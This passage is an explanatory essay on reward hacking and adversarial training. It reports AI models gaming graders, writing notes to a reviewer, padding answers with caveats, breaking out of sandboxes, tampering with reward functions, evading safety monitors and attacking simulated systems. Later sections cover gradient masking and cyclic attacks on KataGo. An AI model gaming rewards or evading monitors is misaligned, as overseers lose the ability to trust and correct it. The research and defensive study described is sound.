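
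### Rolling back the model

Repairing an environment stops it from rewarding an exploit, but doesn't remove what the model has already learned there. In February 2026, Anthropic decided to undo the learning as well. It discarded three days of reinforcement learning on a model called Claude Mythos Preview, returned to an earlier checkpoint, and changed the environments before continuing (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

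One warning sign was that the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some environments mentioned a reviewer in their instructions, but the model also wrote these notes in tasks that mentioned none. The other sign was that the model piled on disclaimers and caveats, which kept earning it a reward that Anthropic had introduced to encourage honesty. Enough qualifications make an answer hard to call false, but they also make it less useful and don't make it more honest.

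The notes to the reviewer show that a habit the model had acquired in some environments was now affecting its work in others, where there was no faulty instruction to correct. Repairing only the original environments might therefore not have been enough. OpenAI uses the term reward-seeking for a more general version of this, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to what it thinks its grader rewards. Training checkpoints of several leading models explicitly reason about what the grader will reward. Such a model could search for exploits even in an environment that nobody has tested yet.

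*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which exploitative strategies learned in flawed environments transferred in "structured but limited ways". These strategies can also pass from a capable model to others that learn from its outputs. Ordinary performance measures sometimes stayed the same or improved while a model learned to exploit its environment, so a developer who watched only those measures could miss the problem.

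A rollback therefore depends on noticing the problem early. Anthropic detected reward hacking in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, only late in training. It has since expanded its monitoring from a handful of classifiers to an automated review of every environment before and during training.

### More environments than reviewers could check

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to decide on each one the automated review flagged. Exploits and configuration errors built up faster than staff could remove them. The company also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because a model could learn to hide its thinking.

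In April, the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software that runs them and set a common standard for environments and rewards. Meanwhile, the teams responsible for individual environments tested and repaired them, and every repaired environment had to pass a new review before returning to training.

During the freeze, Anthropic reviewed its production mixture and flagged more than 10% of the environments. The flags covered broken tasks and configuration errors as well as exploits, so the share that a model could hack was probably smaller. But the figure excludes flaws that the review missed, and Anthropic acknowledges that some still get through.

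Human reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. A stronger hack agent would not have helped in those cases, because the search had already found the flaws but nobody patched them. Anthropic is making warnings harder to dismiss and wants to make them more precise, which suggests that reviewers were also getting many warnings that really were false alarms.

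The freeze solved the problem of speed by stopping production, which a company can do only occasionally. After incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests, Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several more weeks. Most have resumed, but some were still paused at the end of August, pending manual review or an improved monitor.

That monitor is a classifier for attempts to escape the training environment. Penalizing what a fixed monitor detects can teach a model to avoid detection instead of behaving as its developers intended. Anthropic modified the training version of its classifier to avoid rewarding evasion, but has not published a test of how well the modification works.

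### Training on 80 flawed environments

To find out what its repairs might have prevented, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 real environments that a model had exploited in an earlier run or that reviewers had judged hackable. It then tested the trained model in simulations, where another language model generated the response to every action.

The trained model pursued high scores even when this required harmful actions. It broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated computers belonging to Anthropic and to outsiders. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on biological weapons when a grader rewarded it. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task.

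Anthropic ran the security simulations on a version of the model from before this training and on several of its public models, and none of them misbehaved to the same degree. The comparison with the earlier version is the most informative because the two versions differ only in the additional training. It is good evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that a large amount of reward hacking can make a model willing to take a long series of harmful actions for the sake of a score.

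A later assessment by Anthropic measured how often models attacked in one of these simulations, which was based on an incident in which OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. The version trained to hack rewards attacked the simulated site in 38% of runs, with an uncertainty range of roughly 26% to 52%. Eight production models never attacked it. The attack was deliberately easy, so the difference reflects willingness more than skill.

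Anthropic says its work in the spring is a major reason its production models are unlikely to behave like this, but the experiment does not establish that. It used only environments with known flaws, whereas a production run mixes them with many sound ones, and nobody has reported how the effect changes with the proportion of flawed environments. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored zero in the Hugging Face simulation, but the April repairs could not have protected it, because an early version was already in testing in January, before the freeze. Earlier screening may have protected it.

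The differences between production models are also hard to explain. In another set of simulations, a task was impossible without probing or crossing the sandbox boundary. Claude Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, the newer Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic suspects reward hacking is the main cause of such differences and believes removing exploitable environments helped the newer models, but says it has not confirmed a root cause.

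Other changes could have contributed. Anthropic found that adding environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced one of the faults behind the real break-ins, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing the task. That fault did not become more common during the training runs the company examined, which suggests that the environments in those runs were not directly rewarding it. Anthropic does not regard cheating in training as the only cause of the incidents or of misalignment in general.

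A much more direct way to measure the benefit of the repairs would be to train two otherwise identical models on the full production mixture, one with the flawed environments and one with the repaired versions. This would be expensive, and one of the models might be too dangerous to use.

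## Image classifiers: robustness to the attack used in training

Comparisons like that are quick to run with image classifiers, because researchers can train a small one in minutes, change one detail of the hardening and train it again. Researchers have published hundreds of hardened classifiers over the past decade, and others have attacked many of them using methods the original tests left out.

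An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. In the terms used for the earlier cases, the classifier is the verifier, the algorithm that computes the change is the exploiter, and the adversarial example is the exploit.

### A minimum over a maximum

Adversarial training alternates between attack and repair, as the hacker-fixer loops do, but it does so thousands of times, once for every batch of training images. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, write its goal as:

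min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is its correct label, and f_θ is the network with weights θ. The loss ℓ is large when the network gives a wrong answer. Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make, and δ is one of them. The inner maximization finds the attacker's best response to the current network, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that response.

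Δ usually contains every change that moves no colour value by more than a limit ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, ε is usually 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Each photograph has 3,072 colour values, so even counting only whole-number changes, there are about 10³⁷⁸⁰ possibilities. Nobody can check them all, so developers use an attack to approximate the maximum.

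The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step. It calculates whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss, then changes them all at once. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recalculates the direction after each one, without leaving Δ. PGD is normally a much stronger attack, but training with seven steps takes about seven times as long as ordinary training.

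### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on one-step attacks is the older method, and it often failed. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, studied a large classifier that resisted the one-step attack used to train it but not many-step attacks. They pointed out that the training goal has two very different solutions. The network can become hard to fool, or its loss can become so sharply curved around each image that a single step no longer produces an effective attack. The training loss is low in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

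The classifier had found the second solution and learned to make the attack weaker, which Tramèr and colleagues compared to reward hacking. Its error rate was 26.6% when the team computed the changes on the classifier itself, and 36.3% when they computed them on an undefended network and reused them, even though the second attack used less information about the classifier.

The remedy was to compute some of the training attacks on other, fixed networks, which the network being trained could not influence. One of the resulting classifiers won the first round of a 2017 competition in which the attackers couldn't see its weights. The accompanying guarantee covers a new attacker only if that attacker is not much stronger, on average, than those used in training.

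Wong and colleagues later showed that the difference between success and failure can be small. They trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 in several ways and tested each version with a 50-step PGD attack run from ten random starting points.

| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unchanged images | Accuracy under PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
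| One step, training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 |
| One step from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| The same, with a step of 10 units | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| The same, with a step of 16 units | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| Seven steps (PGD) | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

This failure is called catastrophic overfitting. Within a couple of passes through the training data, a fairly robust network loses all its resistance to PGD but still resists FGSM. A developer who tested only with FGSM or looked only at ordinary accuracy would miss the problem, since the network with the highest ordinary accuracy in the table had lost its resistance to PGD.

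Wong and colleagues suspected that networks collapsed because the attacks used in training lacked variety. Without a random start, FGSM changes nearly every colour value by the maximum allowed, so the network is never trained on smaller changes. When they ran PGD on a collapsed network, it tended to find changes between zero and that maximum. These are close to the changes that training had blocked, much like a nearest unblocked strategy.

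Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, disagreed about the cause. They concluded that a random start helps because it makes the average change smaller, so a single step approximates the loss better, and that variety was not crucial. That would also explain their finding that random starts fail at larger budgets. Longer training can make them fail too. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a random start only delayed the collapse from the 20th pass through the data to the 70th.

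Wong and colleagues detected the collapse with little computation by running a five-step attack on a single batch of images after each training pass, and they stopped training if accuracy suddenly dropped. Training against a weak attack can therefore provide most of the hardening if the network is regularly checked with a stronger one. However, stopping early preserved only part of the robustness, and the network was much less accurate on unchanged images.

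One-step training is also safer when the network is already robust. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, took large networks that others had already made robust and adapted them to new image datasets. Plain FGSM did not collapse at budgets of 4 or 8. It took about a quarter as long as PGD, and on one type of network its robust accuracy was on average only 0.39 and 1.39 percentage points lower than PGD's at those two budgets, respectively.

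Overfitting appeared at budgets of around 12 to 16 when they retrained all the weights, but not even at 32 when they retrained only the final layer. A different network, trained from scratch with a budget of 8, ended with almost no resistance to PGD. Plausibly, the weak attack mainly had to preserve existing robustness during retraining, so the retraining result doesn't show that the attack could have created it.

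### Robustness to one attack at a time

The gap in robustness between training and test attacks remains large in some recent work. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) hardened five detectors that classify images of faces as genuine or manipulated. They used FGSM, PGD and FPBA, the last of which was designed specifically for such detectors. The table gives the lowest and highest share of attacked images that the five hardened detectors misclassified.

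| Attack used in training | FGSM success | PGD success | FPBA success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (average) | 71.7% | 99.6% | 85.8% |
| FGSM | 0.05–1.4% | 7.9–72.0% | 24.9–68.5% |
| PGD | 7.0–42.7% | 0.01–0.3% | 10.9–37.9% |
| FPBA | 13.6–48.2% | 38.7–66.0% | 0.01–6.7% |
| All three | 0.3–4.6% | 0.1–0.2% | 0.1–7.3% |

Training on one attack almost eliminated that attack's success but left the others fairly successful. Even training on PGD, the strongest of the three attacks on undefended detectors, left FGSM with a success rate of up to 42.7%. On faces from a different dataset, training on FGSM raised the average success rate of the three attacks from 53.0% to 66.1%.

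The method was probably part of the reason, because Serrano and colleagues seem to have computed the training images in advance, whereas Wong and colleagues recomputed the attack on the current network at every step. With a fixed set of attacked images, a detector can learn to recognise the traces of one attack. The test images were also fixed and came from undefended detectors, so an attacker who worked directly on the hardened detectors would probably succeed more often than the table suggests.

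### Defences that disabled the test

FGSM and PGD both rely on the gradient, which describes how the loss responds to a small change in each colour value. A defence can make the gradient useless without removing any of the classifier's errors, which researchers call gradient masking. The attacks then fail to find the errors, and the defence looks robust. Catastrophic overfitting produces masking by accident, but some developers built it into their designs, often without realising that it was the main source of their good results.

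*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine had been claimed, without formal proof, to be robust against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on masking, and attacks adapted to each defence fully defeated six of these and partly defeated the seventh. The two defences that held up were both forms of adversarial training.

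One of the defeated defences converted each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, which made the gradient unusable. Its developers also trained the network against an attack they had designed for this encoding, and reported 80% accuracy under it. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 30%. Ordinary adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%, so the defence had made the network less robust.

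In the developers' own tests, images computed on a different network had reduced the accuracy to 67%, further than the attack with full access had. An attacker with full access should always do at least as well as one without it. Athalye and colleagues listed this discrepancy among five warning signs of masking, along with a one-step attack that beats a many-step one.

Other researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list does not cover every form of masking, so a defence can pass and still be vulnerable. Developers who know the checklist in advance can also overfit a defence to it, as they can to any other fixed test.

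By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, an attack designed for that particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of each. Most added no robustness. The team chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so the results do not give a failure rate for the whole field, but the team did not leave out any defence that withstood its attacks.

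The original tests had often reused an attack that once defeated another defence. In other cases, the attack maximised a score that did not match its goal. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected one of the thirteen defences to survive, because its developers seemed to have done everything right. But the score in the developers' attack rewarded progress that did not help it get past the defence, so the test itself had a misspecified objective. With a better-chosen score, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%.

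Several teams combined a new idea with adversarial training and got less robustness than adversarial training gives alone, because they trained against too weak an attack. Tramèr and colleagues add an informal rule that, for any given attack, somebody can build a non-robust defence that stops it. Resisting a published attack is therefore only a sanity check. A 2025 re-examination of defences for language models found the same gap between fixed and adaptive tests.

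### Robustness that has lasted

Training against a strong attack within an exactly defined set of allowed changes has a much better record. An influential 2018 classifier trained with PGD was reported to be about 46% accurate under attack on CIFAR-10. It still scores 44.04% on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The classifier that Wong and colleagues trained with a one-step attack scores 43.21%, so even a weak training attack can give lasting robustness when training doesn't collapse.

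The best entry now reaches 73.71% under attack and 93.68% on unchanged images. It is a far larger network, and its developers added 300 million synthetic images to the training data. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it in first place. Changes of at most eight units can still make it misclassify about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the best result on RobustBench is 42.66%.

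Hardened classifiers also tend to be less accurate on unchanged images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 of them from the leaderboard with conventionally trained classifiers of the same or a similar design. The hardened classifiers' accuracy on these images was lower by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 points, depending on the dataset and the type of change. Many of the comparisons use a similar design because nobody had published a result for the exact one.

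A leaderboard with a standard test encourages overfitting to that test. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced one such leaderboard, therefore asks outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, and the leaderboard lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. An adaptive attack changed the result for MeanSparse, a defence that adds an extra operation to the top-ranked classifier. MeanSparse raised the standard score from 73.71% to 75.28%, which would have been a record. Under an attack adapted to the extra operation, accuracy was 73.10%, slightly below the original classifier's score. Bunzel nevertheless names MeanSparse as the most robust model, based on the standard score.

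When the set of allowed changes is exactly defined, developers of small networks can sometimes prove that no change in the set would fool the network on a given image, rather than rely on an attack failing to find one. Wong and colleagues trained networks to read handwritten digits and calculated the share of test images that no allowed change could make the network misread. For the one-step network, this was 96.8% at a small budget, compared with 97.53% accuracy under PGD, so the attack had missed very little. The calculation was too slow for larger budgets or more complex images.

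### When the attack leaves the set

Most reward specifications have no such set. A coding agent can submit any program and run any command it has access to, and no measure of distance separates small changes from large ones. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after a change of eight units, so the correct label is known for every image in the set, but two programs that differ by one line may deserve opposite grades, and someone has to work out which grade is right. Programs also can't change by tiny amounts as colours can, so a gradient helps much less in approximating the worst case.

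Structural fixes can supply part of what is missing. Zeng and colleagues put the grader in a separate container, which limited the files a submission could pass on but not their contents. To get closer to the guarantee for images, a developer would have to restrict the contents too, perhaps by accepting a number or a short structured answer instead of a program. That would exclude many of the tasks that agents are supposed to learn.

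Even for images, the set of allowed changes reflects what researchers can measure more than what attackers will do. In *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks*, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2024) argue that real attackers are unlikely to keep to small, bounded changes, and that defenders rarely know every attack they will face. They built a benchmark from eighteen new attacks to test robustness to attacks that defenders did not foresee.

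An attack can leave the set by limiting the total change to an image instead of the change to each colour value, which lets it concentrate the change in a few places. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that, for ten classifiers from the leaderboard, accuracy under attack averaged 23.5 points lower when only the worst result across several such limits counted. The classifiers were robust within the original set, but a developer who called them "robust" without that qualification would have claimed too much.

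One response is to train on several types of change at once. Training the deepfake detectors on all three attacks kept each attack's success rate below 8%. But when Serrano and colleagues trained on two attacks and tested with the third, the third succeeded in 29.7% to 35.7% of attempts. The rate for undefended detectors was 71.7% to 99.6%, so some of the protection carried over. Still, the third attack succeeded at many times the rate of an attack included in training, even though it had not been adapted to the defence.

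## Go and StarCraft: repeated rounds of attack and defence

Unlike coding tasks, Go has exact rules that determine every legal move and the winner of every finished game, so an attacker can't win by doing something the game was never meant to allow. The best programs also play far better than any human. If repeated patching can make a system secure, Go should be one of the easier places to do it. Since 2022, researchers have repeatedly attacked one program, KataGo, while its developer and others have tried to repair it.

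### KataGo and its search

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who then controls more of the board wins.

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network estimates which moves in a position are promising and how likely each side is to win. The search then plays out some of those moves and has the network evaluate the resulting positions. Each visit is one step of this search, so the number of visits per move measures how much KataGo calculates before playing. Without any search, it plays about as well as a top-100 European player. With about 64 visits per move it is superhuman, and with 4,096 it is much stronger than the best humans.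 Ten million visits would take over an hour per move on an expensive home computer.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Self-play is a kind of adversarial training, since each side looks for the other's mistakes, and idealised versions of it provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But an agent trained this way faces only opponents that play as it does, which can leave it vulnerable to unfamiliar strategies. In an earlier experiment with simulated humanoid robots, one robot had to get past another. An attacker trained for 3% as long as its victim learned to win by falling over and curling into a ball, which threw the victim off balance.

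### The first attack and a rule against passing

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, used a similar method on KataGo, training a second network to beat a frozen copy of it. The attacker could not read the weights of KataGo's network, but it could query the network to predict KataGo's replies during its own search. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

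The first successful attacker claimed one corner of the board and left stray stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed while those stones were still on the board, and the attacker then passed too, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules that KataGo was trained on, empty points count for neither player if stones of both colours border them, so KataGo got no credit for most of its territory. This attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

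Wang and colleagues blocked the attack with a hard-coded rule that stops KataGo from passing until a pass can no longer change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. The patched program was almost as strong as before, winning 46% of its games against the unpatched one. Every version of this exploit depends on a premature pass, which the rule prevents, so the rule was close to a structural fix.

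### The cyclic attack

The team had added the rule partly to force the attacker to find a more interesting strategy, and it then found the cyclic attack. The attacker places a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround the group with a ring, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often doesn't fall until one move before the ring is captured. KataGo could have saved the ring at many earlier points by capturing the small group inside.

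This attacker won 97.3% of games against KataGo's 2022 network at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, so extra search helped but was not a practical defence. The attacker loses to amateurs, which means it beats KataGo by exploiting a particular weakness.

Other Go programs share the weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One member of the team, a strong Go player, learned the method from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that should make a professional unbeatable.

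David Wu, who created KataGo, gave a likely explanation in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Players use rules of thumb to judge whether a group is safe from capture, and the network seems to have learned something similar. Those rules can fail for a group that loops back on itself. Such groups are rare in self-play, so the network gets little training on the exception. People find these shapes confusing too, but usually understand them after a short explanation.

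### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began patching the network by starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-made positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the attack.

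Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks that had received more of this training, and two other defences. One defence used nine rounds of training, each alternating between an attacker and KataGo. The other used a different type of neural network. The table shows how new attackers fared. The cost column compares training compute, and an attacker's total includes the training of any earlier attacker it was built from.

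| Defender | Attacker | Attacker's cost as a share of defender's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, undefended | Original cyclic attacker | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits, 72% at 10 million |
| December 2023 network, hand-made positions | "Gift" attacker | 6% | 91% at 512 visits |
| December 2023 network, hand-made positions | Retrained cyclic attacker | 13% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
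| May 2024 network, hand-made positions | Retrained cyclic attacker | 9% | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
| Network after nine rounds | Attacker from the ninth round | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| Network after nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 5% | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| New type of network | Retrained cyclic attacker | 467% | 78% at 65,536 visits |

### Hand-made positions

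Training on hand-made positions cut the original attacker's win rate to 0%. In their summary, Tseng and colleagues report that retraining the attacker raised its win rate to 92%, with 8% of the computing used for the defence. They don't state how much search the defender used for the 92% figure, and the win rates in the table, at 4,096 visits or more, are lower.

The gift attack exploits Go's repetition rule and doesn't involve rings. The rule forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position, so that games can't go on forever. The attacker sets up a position in which KataGo gives up two stones, apparently to take one back. Taking it back would repeat an earlier position, so it is illegal, and the attacker's seemingly lost stones survive. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its input even marks the moves that the rule forbids. The attack worked much less well when KataGo searched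 more.

KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attacker and the retrained cyclic attacker to the training data in February 2024. By May, the gift attacker's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to zero (no wins in 200 games), and the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. But Tseng and colleagues trained another cyclic attacker, which captured larger, elongated rings and won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits.

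That attacker also took little compute to train. The researchers built it by continuing an earlier attacker's training for 293 GPU-days (days of computing on one graphics processor), less than 1% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network. Adapting the original attacker to the May 2023 network had taken about 1,155 GPU-days and produced a lower win rate. So a further year of patching did not increase the compute needed for the next attack, although chance and the choice of starting point may explain some of the difference.

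### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The nine-round defence was closer to the hacker-fixer loops used for coding tasks. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest attacker until its win rate stopped improving. It played 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. Then the attacker trained against the retrained KataGo. Each started from its own version from the previous round.

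By the end, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to each attacker it had trained against, provided it had enough search. The ninth and last attacker, which no defender had faced, still won 42% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits, even though the attacker had trained against at most 512.

Tseng and colleagues also trained two held-out attackers without access to the earlier defenders. At 512 visits of search, one won 81% of games and the other 91%, but at 4,096 visits they won only 4% and 5%. If these attackers had been the only test, the defender would have looked secure at high search, but it was still vulnerable there to the ninth attacker.

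The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers were similarly misleading. They did poorly against the defenders they had trained to beat, even when those defenders searched very little, so a developer using the usual stopping rule could have stopped after any of these rounds and declared the network robust. The ninth attacker later beat all three defenders, even when they searched a lot. The weaker attackers had most likely become stuck on a poor strategy or trained too briefly.

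A stalled attacker is not a reliable sign of security. The original cyclic attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against high search. The separately trained attackers also stopped improving, but nobody can tell from their training curves whether they were about to find one too.

The defence also made KataGo a weaker player. At 4,096 visits, the network from the ninth round lost 66% of its games against the undefended network it started from. Hand-made positions avoided most of this loss of strength because they were only a tiny share of training.

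### A different kind of network

KataGo's developer had suggested that the weakness might come from the network's convolutional design, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. A ring of stones can be much larger than a neighbourhood, so the network might fail to detect that the ring is closed. All the programs known to be vulnerable probably used convolutional networks.

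Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached roughly the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. Before any training against it, the original attacker won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. The attacker's training used more computing in total than the transformer's, but most of that went into its original training against KataGo. Adapting the attacker took less computing than training the transformer.

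So convolution can't be the whole explanation. Other possible causes include self-play, which all these programs used. *ResTNet* (2024) combines the two designs and substantially lowers a cyclic attacker's average success rate from 70.44%, but that result is for an existing attack.

### Costlier attacks, but no secure defence

These results can be read favourably. Each defence made at least some attacks harder, and two of the three new attacks on the nine-round network nearly stopped working at 4,096 visits. An opponent who could not train an attacker would have had to find a new trick by hand. Tseng and colleagues also found that stopping any fixed attack took little compute, which suggests that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

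The less favourable reading is that every defence lost to a newly trained attacker, usually one trained with much less compute than the defender. Most of these attackers just used another version of the cyclic attack. An amateur who knows about that attack can avoid almost every version, so the defenders had not learned what a person learns from a few examples.

I think the second reading should matter more to anyone who wants to call a system secure, while the first is relevant to a developer who only needs to make attacks difficult.

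### Why the rounds stayed close to one attack

The nine attackers differed in detail. The first kept a small, secure group inside the ring, and the second kept a very large one. The seventh and eighth built the inside group around repeated small captures, while the ninth used a compact diamond shape. A human player would respond to all of these in the same way, but KataGo had to learn to handle each one almost separately.

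Part of the reason is that each attacker continued training from the one before, which already used a cyclic attack, and once a variant started winning there was little pressure to look for anything else. But one of the separately trained attackers started from an early version that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, and it still arrived at one. The weakness was apparently large enough for quite different searches to find it.

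The number of variants is also very large. Wu points out that the outcome of a fight between groups depends on how much room each has, whether they share it, how many groups are involved, and much else. If there were, for illustration, just six such features with three possibilities each, there would be 729 kinds of position, and nine rounds would cover only a few of them unless the network generalised.

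More rounds would help only if developers had enough computing to train the attackers. Over the nine rounds, training the defenders took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. By the later rounds, the team was limiting each attacker's training to save computing, which probably produced some of the weak attackers that made defenders look robust. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less computing.

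### KataGo in 2026

In the Go Magic interview, published in March 2026, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong. He credited the added training examples. But he called the underlying problem "still unsolved" because some unusual combination of features can still fool the network.

KataGo has since gained transformer networks of its own. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from a Go analysis service, reports stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. This claim is about ordinary positions, and the earlier transformer's losses are a reason not to assume that the improvement holds against trained attackers.

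Ordinary matches don't show whether KataGo can resist exploits either. 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, reported that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. He apparently won by playing well rather than by using an exploit, so the match measured KataGo's general strength.

### Cycling and the case for more opponents

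Both Go teams suggested training against a population of opponents instead of one. The simplest argument for this comes from rock-paper-scissors. If an agent always plays rock, its opponent learns to play paper. The agent then learns to play scissors, the opponent returns to rock, and the agent moves on to paper. In this pattern, called cycling, each step improves the agent's play against the latest opponent, but the agent is always as exploitable as it was at the start.

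Fictitious play, a method from the early 1950s, avoids the problem by responding to the whole history of play. Suppose an agent starts with rock. In each later round it picks the best reply to the average of all its past choices, switching when two replies are equally good. Its first ten choices are rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock and paper, a mixture of four rocks, three papers and three scissors. An opponent who knows this mixture does best by always playing paper, which wins four times in ten and loses three, for an average gain of 0.1 per game. Against an agent that always plays its latest choice, the opponent would gain 1 per game. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture eventually approaches one that cannot be exploited.

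Policy-space response oracles, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, extend this idea to games too large to list every strategy. The method keeps a population of trained agents and repeats four steps:

1. Play the agents against each other and record the average results in a table.
2. Use the table to choose a mixture of agents, for example one that no agent in the population can beat.
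3. Train a new agent to do as well as possible against that mixture.
4. Add the new agent to the population.

In rock-paper-scissors, a population that starts with only rock adds paper in the first pass. Paper beats rock, so the mixture becomes all paper, and the second pass adds scissors. With all three present, the mixture is one third of each, and no new agent can gain an advantage against it. Training against only the newest agent would bring back the cycling, and training against an equal mixture of all past agents is a version of fictitious play.

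The guarantee depends on the third step. If reinforcement learning fails to find a winning reply that exists, the method stops adding opponents too early, just as the hacker-fixer loop stops when its hacker fails. Keeping a population prevents old opponents from being forgotten, but the search can still miss new ones.

The nine-round Go defender lost because the earlier attackers had not prepared it for the next variant. It had not forgotten how to beat the old attackers, since its training data still included games from all earlier rounds and it continued to win against them. A population would therefore have to include more varied attackers as well as keeping the old ones.

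Training against a fixed population can also leave an agent exploitable by an opponent that learns. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains agents against 43 simple programs with different strategies and, in some games, against another agent that is learning at the same time. Playing the programs trains the agent to exploit predictable play, while playing the other learning agent discourages it from becoming predictable itself. The combination balanced high scores against low exploitability.

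### AlphaStar's league

The best-known large population of agents is the one behind AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II. In this video game, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, without seeing most of what the opponent is doing. Many strategies beat some opponents and lose to others, so cycling is a serious risk. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) describes a league with three kinds of agent, all of which first learned to imitate human games.

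The main agents are the ones the team wanted to make strong. They play about a third of their games against themselves and most of the rest against saved copies of everyone in the league. They meet difficult opponents more often. One version of the rule gives each opponent a weight of

(1 − x)^p

where x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and p controls how strongly the rule favours hard ones. With p = 2, opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time have weights of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. The agent would play about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games against them.

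Main exploiters train only to beat the main agents, so they can specialise in a single weakness, as the Go attackers did. League exploiters look for strategies that beat the whole league. Saved copies of both join the league, and the main agents then have to learn to counter them.

The league also resets its main exploiters, and sometimes its league exploiters, to the version that imitates humans. This encourages them to search afresh instead of refining the last exploit. The nine attackers in Go never had to search afresh. Human games also supply a range of strategies that self-play might not discover.

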